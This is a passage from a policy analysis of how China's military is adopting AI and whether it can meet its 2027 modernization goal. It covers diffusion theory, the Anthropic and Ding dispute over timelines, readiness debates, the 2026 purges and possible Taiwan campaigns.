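- On electricity's timetable, counting from the breakthroughs of the early 2010s, the largest effects could take until around the 2050s.

That would be at least fifteen years after the PLA's 2035 target for becoming intelligentized. If the prediction about logistics is right, outsiders may learn more from the Chinese units that already use AI to manage supplies than from the swarm demonstrations.

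The 2050s date is the least secure of these predictions. Ding and Dafoe note that each general-purpose technology may be adopted faster than the last. The length of a delay also depends on the starting date chosen. The Royal Navy had a rough worldwide radio network 26 years after Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves, but only 14 years after it first equipped a fleet with wireless. Partial adoption can also be decisive. British codebreaking and the Russian disaster at Tannenberg both came decades before militaries were thoroughly electrified. If the PLA spread AI to only a few well-chosen units, such as those that find ships for its missile crews, it could do great damage while its other units still used paper records.

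The comparison with Russia is also imperfect because imperial Russia had no leading electrical companies, whereas China has several of the world's best AI developers. Under Ding and Dafoe's theory, a strong AI industry should help the PLA if enough skilled people and working products reach it.

Other scholars expect general-purpose technologies to narrow military gaps. Daniel Drezner argued in 2019 that they spread quickly from leaders to laggards, because private firms develop them and their fixed costs are fairly low. Michael Horowitz described a similar possibility for AI. Ding and Dafoe answer that acquiring a technology, such as the dynamo, is different from adopting it throughout an army. Drezner discussed Ding's 2024 book in a 2025 roundtable, *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, under the heading "An Apolitical Theory of Great-Power Transitions." Politics could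 affect how quickly China adopts AI, because the party commands the army and has great power over companies. It can order both to use AI, although it can't end a shortage of engineers that way.

### "Weeks, not years"

The sharpest disagreement over timing came in May 2026 from *2028*, a policy paper by the American AI company Anthropic. The paper argued that when a new model becomes capable of something like autonomous targeting or swarm coordination, the government controlling it can field that capability in "weeks, not years." It added that AI increasingly speeds up the development of new AI. Anthropic has an interest in predicting a short timeline because it competes with Chinese developers and wants tighter controls on the chips they can buy, though the estimate may still be right.

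Ding replied about two weeks later in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his newsletter ChinAI. He restated his finding that electrification took decades to transform militaries and suggested that AI's main effect on national power might be ten or more years away. He also pointed out that Anthropic's source for "weeks" was a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where the cycle of developing and testing weapons has become very short. Ukrainian engineers can learn from the front every day, but engineers supplying an army at peace cannot.

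How fast a capability spreads probably depends on what it needs besides an AI model. Anthropic gives the example of finding flaws in software. With early access to its Mythos Preview model, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. A military hacking unit with such a model could plausibly become more dangerous within weeks, since it needs little else besides skilled people and computers. Targeting also requires sensors, data links, realistic tests and trained crews, and on those the evidence from the PLA's own journals favors Ding's argument.

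AI that speeds up its own development is a harder problem for Ding's argument. ChinAI acknowledges that it could break the historical pattern, but points to an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a product without writing any code by hand. They had to reorganize their work around the AI agents, and spent every Friday for a time cleaning up poor output. Ding asks how long such adjustments would take across an entire military. The example also counts against him, because a tiny team did complete the reorganization. One reader who admired his book objected that, apart from a sentence, he had dismissed the possibility of very rapid improvement.

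That objection is persuasive. People had to redesign factories to use electric motors, but an AI agent can do some of the work of its own adoption, such as writing the code that connects it to an old database, converting records into a usable format and teaching new users. This could remove some of the delays that Ding and Dafoe found in the history of electricity. It would help less with missing recordings of enemy radar or commanders who refuse to trust the software. Faster progress can even increase the backlog of untested models, if each new one arrives before the PLA has finished testing the last.

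Ding's evidence that China adopts more slowly needs updating too. In 2026, ChinAI put the share of Chinese businesses using cloud computing at half the US rate. Ding had told the Senate in 2023 that American firms' average adoption rate in 2018 was above 85%, more than double the Chinese rate. If the 2026 figure rests on new data, the ratio has barely changed in eight years, which would be strong evidence of a persistent deficit. But ChinAI gives no year for the figure, and cloud computing is only a prerequisite for much of AI use, so the comparison doesn't show how quickly Chinese firms are adopting AI itself.

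Ding also disputes the common view that China is better than the United States at combining civilian and military technology. His paper *The Best of Both Worlds?* measures how far the two sectors share research, technical knowledge, infrastructure and investment, and concludes that China lags significantly. His publication list had the paper under revision for *Security Studies* in April 2026, and ChinAI listed it as forthcoming in May. The journal does not seem to have published it since, so other scholars have had little chance to test the measure.

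CSET's researchers, who have studied PLA purchasing from civilian firms, are more impressed. In CSET's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*, Cole McFaul remarked on the "sheer ambition" and wide range of the projects. Both views can be right, because a military can approach hundreds of companies and still use their knowledge inefficiently.

Anthropic and Ding agree on more than the tone of their exchange suggests. Anthropic treats domestic adoption as a separate front of the competition and warns that China could make up for weaker models by integrating them faster. It also reports that China is severely short of chips, with Huawei on course to produce only 4% as much computing power as the American chipmaker Nvidia in 2026. That shortage would slow adoption too, because companies need chips to run models for users as well as to train them.

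### Is Chinese AI still overrated?

In 2023 Ding, Helen Toner and Jenny Xiao wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that China "trails years, not months" behind its competitors in large language models. Ding quoted the line to the Senate that September. He blamed political limits on speech, a shortage of good Chinese-language data, dependence on foreign breakthroughs and restricted access to chips, and expected the American lead to last. This claim is separate from the diffusion deficit, though the two are easily confused.

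The United States is still ahead, but the description of its lead as "years, not months" is out of date. In May 2026 Anthropic put the lead at "at least several months," though it said such estimates were uncertain. Any assumption from 2023 that the PLA would have to use models several years behind America's needs revising.

Ding's diffusion deficit, the gap between China's capacity to innovate and its ability to spread new technology, does not depend on Chinese models lagging behind foreign ones. Better models raise China's innovation capacity, so if adoption has not kept up, the deficit has grown. Anthropic attributes part of the catching up to distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation is a quick way to absorb foreign technology, so at least China's leading laboratories are good at one form of diffusion. Model rankings do not show whether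 a factory in Henan or a supply battalion in Tibet can also absorb new technology quickly.

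## Whether the 2027 goal is realistic

The date 2027 can refer to an official Chinese modernization goal, an American estimate of what that goal requires, or sometimes a decision by Xi to invade Taiwan. The goal is public, the American estimate rests partly on secret intelligence, and US agencies do not believe that Xi has made such a decision.

### The official goal and the American reading of it

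The official wording of the 2027 goal is vague, because the PLA could meet it without reaching any particular standard. By that year the PLA is to "accelerate the integrated development of mechanization, informatization, and intelligentization" and modernize its theories, organization, personnel and weapons faster, as translated in *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), which the Pentagon wrote for Congress. The Central Military Commission adopted the goal internally in late 2019, and the party announced it in October 2020. The wording for 2035 is stronger, since the PLA is to "basically complete" its modernization by then. Erickson (2026), in *Latest Pentagon Report*, calls the 2027 goal a "waypoint to a waypoint," and Tirk ties an intelligentized force to 2035.

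Xi's most recent instruction fits the later date better. On July 30, 2026, he told the Politburo that the PLA should "gradually build an intelligent military system," according to *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military* (Varma, 2026). The word "gradually" suggests that he expects this to take more than a year. Xi also called for "decisive" advances and said that combat capability was the test of modernization, but he did not specify what level the PLA had to reach. If AI spreads through the PLA as slowly as Ding expects, that alone would not mean the PLA had missed the 2027 goal.

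The American reading is much more demanding. The PLA has linked the goal to three capabilities, which the Pentagon's analysts interpret as follows:

- "Strategic decisive victory" means winning a war at acceptable cost, probably one over Taiwan in which the United States has intervened.
- "Strategic counterbalance" means having enough nuclear and other strategic weapons to deter or restrain that intervention.
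- "Strategic deterrence and control" means keeping other countries from joining in or taking advantage.

The Pentagon's analysts qualify these interpretations with "likely" and "probably", and acknowledge that China has not revealed significant requirements of the goal. But in the executive summary they tell Congress, without this caution, that China expects by the end of 2027 to have a military that could win a war over Taiwan. By the Pentagon's own account, Chinese media described the more limited aims of countering the US military in the region and coercing Taiwan's leaders into negotiating on Beijing's terms, which fall short of conquest.

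Some secret evidence supports the stronger reading. William Burns, then director of the CIA, said in 2023 that the United States knew "as a matter of intelligence" that Xi had told the PLA to be ready by 2027 for a successful invasion (quoted in Altman 2026, *China's Confidence It Can Take Taiwan Is Growing*). Outsiders cannot check the intelligence, and China has never publicly confirmed the order. Even if Burns was right, the order does not show that the PLA will be ready by 2027.

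The 2027 goal is also not an order to attack. In March 2026 the US intelligence agencies assessed that Chinese leaders did not currently plan to invade in 2027 and had no fixed timeline for unification. ODNI (2026), the office that oversees those agencies, added that Chinese officials recognize that an amphibious invasion would carry a high risk of failure. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that this assessment contradicts a widespread interpretation of Burns's remark. The remark itself was about readiness, so the assessment does not contradict it.

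American commanders also use 2027 for their own planning. The date became prominent in March 2021, when Admiral Philip Davidson warned Congress that China could threaten Taiwan within six years. General Ronald Clark, who helped prepare that testimony and now commands the US Army in the Pacific, said in October 2026 that his forces were still working toward 2027. *Could China Invade Taiwan In 2027?* (2026) reports that Clark described the date as a deadline for American preparations rather than a forecast of war.

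### Is the PLA built to fight?

Timothy Heath, a researcher at RAND, doubts that the PLA is trying very hard to prepare for such a war. In *The Chinese Military's Doubtful Combat Readiness* (Heath, 2025), he argues that it remains focused on keeping the Communist Party in power. In his view, new ships and shows of force near Taiwan help the party look strong at home, while political indoctrination takes up time that soldiers could spend on training. Heath acknowledges that Chinese forces often do well in American war games, but he argues in *The Chinese Military Is Built for Politics, Not Fighting Wars* (Heath, 2026) that the PLA's ability to outfight the US military is "seriously overstated." War game designers have to assume how well each side's crews will perform, and they have little recent evidence about the PLA's crews.

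In George Mason University's interview *The Truth Behind Chinese Military With Timothy Heath and John Gordon* (2026), Heath agreed that China was building capabilities it could use against Taiwan, but said the PLA was not "postured and prepared to start a war."

Tirk answers that the party now has another force for crushing unrest, the People's Armed Police. In 2018 the party removed it from the civilian government's chain of command and put it wholly under the Central Military Commission. It later helped suppress the protests in Hong Kong. That leaves most of the PLA free to prepare for war. Tirk notes exceptions, including the Hong Kong garrison and the military districts in Tibet and Xinjiang.

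His best evidence is what the PLA has built. Satellite images show a training base with copies of Taiwan's presidential office and foreign ministry, and a coastal site where armored vehicles can swim ashore, cross obstacles and attack a mock village. The air force has also more than doubled its number of hardened aircraft shelters, which are unlikely to impress the Chinese public and are useful mainly if an airfield is bombed.

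Heath also argues that the PLA is not building the amphibious fleet an invasion would need. Tirk replies that Heath is looking for the wrong vessels, because since 2020 the PLA has increasingly trained with civilian ferries that vehicles can drive onto, and it has bought special barges for unloading follow-on forces at a beach. Using ferries is cheap because they can earn money in peacetime. But they need a reasonably secure place to unload, so the PLA would have to win a beachhead before they could carry most of the army across.

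The widely quoted figure that soldiers spend 40% of their training on politics may not apply to operational units. Tirk traced it to a source on the initial training of enlisted recruits.

Tirk's argument about intentions is more convincing. The aims of a party army and a fighting army also overlap, since taking Taiwan would be a great success for the party and losing a war there could threaten its rule. But copies of buildings cannot show that the troops who practise attacking them would fight well, and the two writers disagree less about readiness than they seem to. Tirk concludes that the PLA has not reached its 2027 benchmark, doubts that Xi believes it will meet every requirement in time, and suggests that the timetable may have been unrealistic from the start.

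### What foreign crews and officers have seen

The November 2026 *Peace Disease* study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) is more useful for assessing competence. Jones and colleagues interviewed foreign operators who had dealt with the PLA at sea, in the air or on land. These operators are well placed to judge how Chinese ships and aircraft operate, but they have seen much less of Chinese headquarters, and nobody has seen those headquarters run a major war.

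The study's concern is mainly that dual command could slow decisions in a fast battle, because a military commander and a political commissar may disagree or wait for each other. The PLA argues that having two leaders makes a unit harder to leave leaderless, and Tirk adds that regulations divide their duties and that Xi wants commissars to be militarily proficient. On submarines, commissars must meet the same military qualifications as their counterparts. That should reduce bad decisions, but the two leaders still have to agree.

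Striking targets that were not planned in advance is a problem more closely related to AI. Planners can choose the missiles for an airfield months ahead, but a destroyer moves, so the PLA has to find it, identify it, assign a weapon, strike, and check whether the strike worked before it moves again. Jones and colleagues think the PLA could have serious trouble doing this quickly. According to Erickson, Pentagon analysts also expect the PLA's services to struggle to coordinate strikes and damage assessment in time. Intelligentization is supposed to speed up this work, but it depends on sensor data and realistic tests that Chinese specialists say are lacking.

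Corruption can weaken the PLA in ways that are less visible than stolen money. CSIS lists defective weapons, false training certificates, and invented logistics and maintenance records. If supply software relied on such records, a brigade might go to war without spare parts that the database lists as in stock. The Pentagon's examples include malfunctioning lids on missile silos and, possibly, a new submarine that sank beside its pier. In 2024 the Pentagon thought the PLA had probably repaired the lids, which suggests that it can recover from such problems.

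Jones and colleagues also call undersea warfare the Chinese navy's "Achilles' heel." This weakness matters a great deal for Taiwan, because American submarines could attack an invasion fleet in the strait. Yet they also found improvement in nearly every area, and they point out that any military, including the American one, would face serious problems in a war between major powers. To win, the PLA only has to be less hampered by its weaknesses than its opponents are by theirs.

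### The purges

On January 24, 2026, China's defense ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the PLA's most senior general, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of its Joint Staff Department. Their fall left the Central Military Commission with only Xi and one general, Zhang Shengmin, a political commissar who had helped run the purges. Joel Wuthnow, of the US National Defense University, wrote in War on the Rocks that if war broke out the next day, there would be "no high command to lead it."

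The purges extend well below the commission. In CSIS's *Assessing Xi's Unprecedented Purges of China's Military*, a collection of expert views from early 2026, M. Taylor Fravel of MIT counted about 176 posts at the top of the PLA. Since 2022, 101 officers who had held posts at those levels had been dismissed or had disappeared, affecting about 52% of the posts. This total is cumulative, so it does not mean that half the posts were empty at once. But replacements are hard to find because more than a third of the pool for the highest regional and service commands is gone, and officers usually serve three to five years in one grade before promotion to the next. If Xi keeps to the usual rules, an officer who joined that pool in 2026 could not be promoted until at least 2029.

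PLA Daily accused Zhang and Liu of corruption, undermining Xi's authority and impeding the 2027 goals. Some foreign analysts think Xi removed them for being too slow to prepare the PLA for war, while others attribute the removals to a power struggle. Thomas Christensen, a political scientist at Columbia University, suggests in the same collection that these explanations may be compatible, because Xi could have taken slow progress as a sign of disloyalty.

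There is more agreement that the purges have hurt readiness for now. The closest thing to a measurement comes from Bonny Lin of CSIS, who compared how quickly the PLA began large exercises around Taiwan after events that angered Beijing. In 2024 it took three to four days. In 2025, when the command responsible for Taiwan had no commander for nine months, it took 19 days in April and 12 in December. The April exercise was also smaller and poorly organized. Four exercises are too few to prove much, and Lin acknowledges that Beijing may have delayed for political reasons. The December exercise was larger and better planned, and it began a week after Xi appointed a commander. This suggests that empty posts caused some of the harm and that filling them can repair it fairly quickly.

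Large operations are likely to suffer most. Tirk expects ordinary units to be able to keep fighting with little interruption, but expects serious trouble for anyone trying to direct several services at once. The spread of AI through the force will probably suffer too, since it requires common data standards and a superior who can make the services accept them. If Lim is right that Xi hopes software will make up for officers he distrusts, the timing is awkward, because the officers have already gone and the intelligentized force is not due until 2035.

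Wuthnow thinks the disruption could lead Xi to postpone the 2027 targets by a few years but could also produce a stronger PLA later, led by younger generals with better technical education. The Pentagon also thinks the long-term effects on Chinese discipline and equipment could be positive. Christensen worries that if Zhang was removed partly because he expressed realistic doubts, his successors have a strong incentive to send Xi only good news. In 2009, Zhang had been unusually frank about the PLA's weaknesses, so his removal may have deprived Xi of one of the people most able to tell him that the PLA was not ready.

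### Ready or not

Chinese leaders have gone to war before their military was ready, as Fravel (2025) argued in *Is China's Military Ready for War?*, an essay in Foreign Affairs. China entered the Korean War in 1950 after years of civil war had devastated its economy. It attacked India in 1962, soon after Mao had purged its most senior officer, and in 1979 it sent an ill-prepared army into Vietnam. These cases show that weakness does not rule out war. They are less useful for estimating how likely a war over Taiwan is, because China fought all three wars across land borders, and an army that struggles on land can usually retreat.

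A month later, Jonathan Czin and John Culver of the Brookings Institution published *Why Xi Still Doesn't Have the Military He Wants* (Czin and Culver, 2025) in Foreign Affairs. Tirk cites it among the sceptical works he is answering, but their podcast discussion with a colleague, *Is China's military as strong as it looks?* (Culver, Czin and Hass, 2026), describes the PLA as technologically advanced and "highly lethal," while also covering the purges. In the CSIS collection, Culver expects the purges to harm combat effectiveness for the next few years but make the PLA more obedient. He also thinks China could punish Taiwan and declare victory without highly coherent command, as long as it did not attempt an invasion or a complete, open-ended blockade.

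Official American assessments have become a little more sceptical about the date. In December 2025 the Pentagon reported "steady progress" toward the 2027 goals, relying largely on information from 2024. Three months later, after Zhang's fall, ODNI called progress on capabilities for Taiwan "steady but uneven." In October 2026 Reuters reported that US officials thought an invasion before 2028 increasingly unlikely, partly because the anti-corruption campaign had delayed readiness. The story, published in The Jerusalem Post as *US officials deem Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely before 2028, sources say*, relies on four anonymous people. They also gave the political reason that Beijing wants to see who wins Taiwan's 2028 election.

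Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the Pacific, sounded more worried on December 5. Altman reports Paparo's figures for the previous 18 months: more than 30 new naval combatants, 200 fighters and over 800 ballistic missiles. Paparo also said that the PLA's training in 2026 was its largest ever and that its confidence was growing. A commander in his position has reason to stress the threat, but ships and aircraft are fairly easy to count. The purges have clearly not stopped weapons production, but his figures do not show whether the new generals can use all this equipment together.

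### What would count as success

Paparo thinks that readiness is a matter of degree and that any announcement of it will be "more or less a political declaration." That is surely right about the official goal, which requires only faster progress, so the party can declare it met in August 2027 with some justification. The American version is harder to meet, and how hard depends on which campaign the PLA has to be ready for. Erickson describes four that the Pentagon considered.

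| Campaign | What the PLA would do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Coercion short of war | Combine military pressure with cyberattacks, economic pressure and perhaps limited strikes | Taiwan might not give in |
| Strikes | Attack Taiwan's defenses and leadership with precision weapons | Coordinating the services and assessing damage quickly |
| Blockade | Cut off sea and air traffic until Taiwan negotiates or surrenders | Keeping it up for a long time |
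| Invasion | Win control of the air and sea, land troops and seize key territory | All of the above, plus supplying an army across the strait |

Even China's ability to blockade Taiwan is in dispute. Christensen thinks a blockade would be relatively easy for China and that Taiwan and the United States could do little to stop it. Culver said in CSIS's *Inside the PLA's Accelerating Modernization* (2025) that the coast guard's ability to sustain one would depend on complex command and control that it had not yet demonstrated in exercises. They may have different lengths of time in mind, since stopping ships for a week is much easier than stopping them for six months while the US Navy escorts convoys.

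Outsiders could still look for signs that the PLA was approaching the harder standard. One would be a blockade exercise lasting several weeks, with the navy, air force and coast guard under one command. Another would be practice against an opposing force that was free to win, with strikes on moving targets not chosen in advance. A third would be landing heavy equipment from ferries and barges in large quantities and in bad weather, then keeping the troops supplied. Permanent commanders would have to be in charge throughout. A military that did all this would deserve to be taken very seriously, but it still would not have proved that it could defeat the United States with losses Xi would accept, and nobody outside his circle knows how much he would accept.

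On present evidence, the PLA is unlikely to meet that standard by the end of 2027. Too many of its senior commanders are new, and its weaknesses in joint operations and against moving targets typically take an army more than a year to fix.

The PLA could nevertheless fight over Taiwan without being intelligentized. A missile needs accurate coordinates and a working guidance system to hit a runway, and a ferry can carry tanks without AI. The Pentagon thinks Chinese strikes would probably be effective out to 1,500 to 2,000 nautical miles from the mainland, far enough to reach American bases in Japan and Guam. The PLA built much of this force during the informatization stage by connecting missiles to satellites and radars.

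AI would matter more once American ships and aircraft joined the war and kept moving. The PLA's main operational concept, Multi-Domain Precision Warfare, assumes it will use AI and large amounts of data to find weak points in the American force and attack them from several directions at once. If the software is not ready in 2027, the PLA would have to make decisions more slowly and fire more missiles at each target, though it has been building a lot of missiles.
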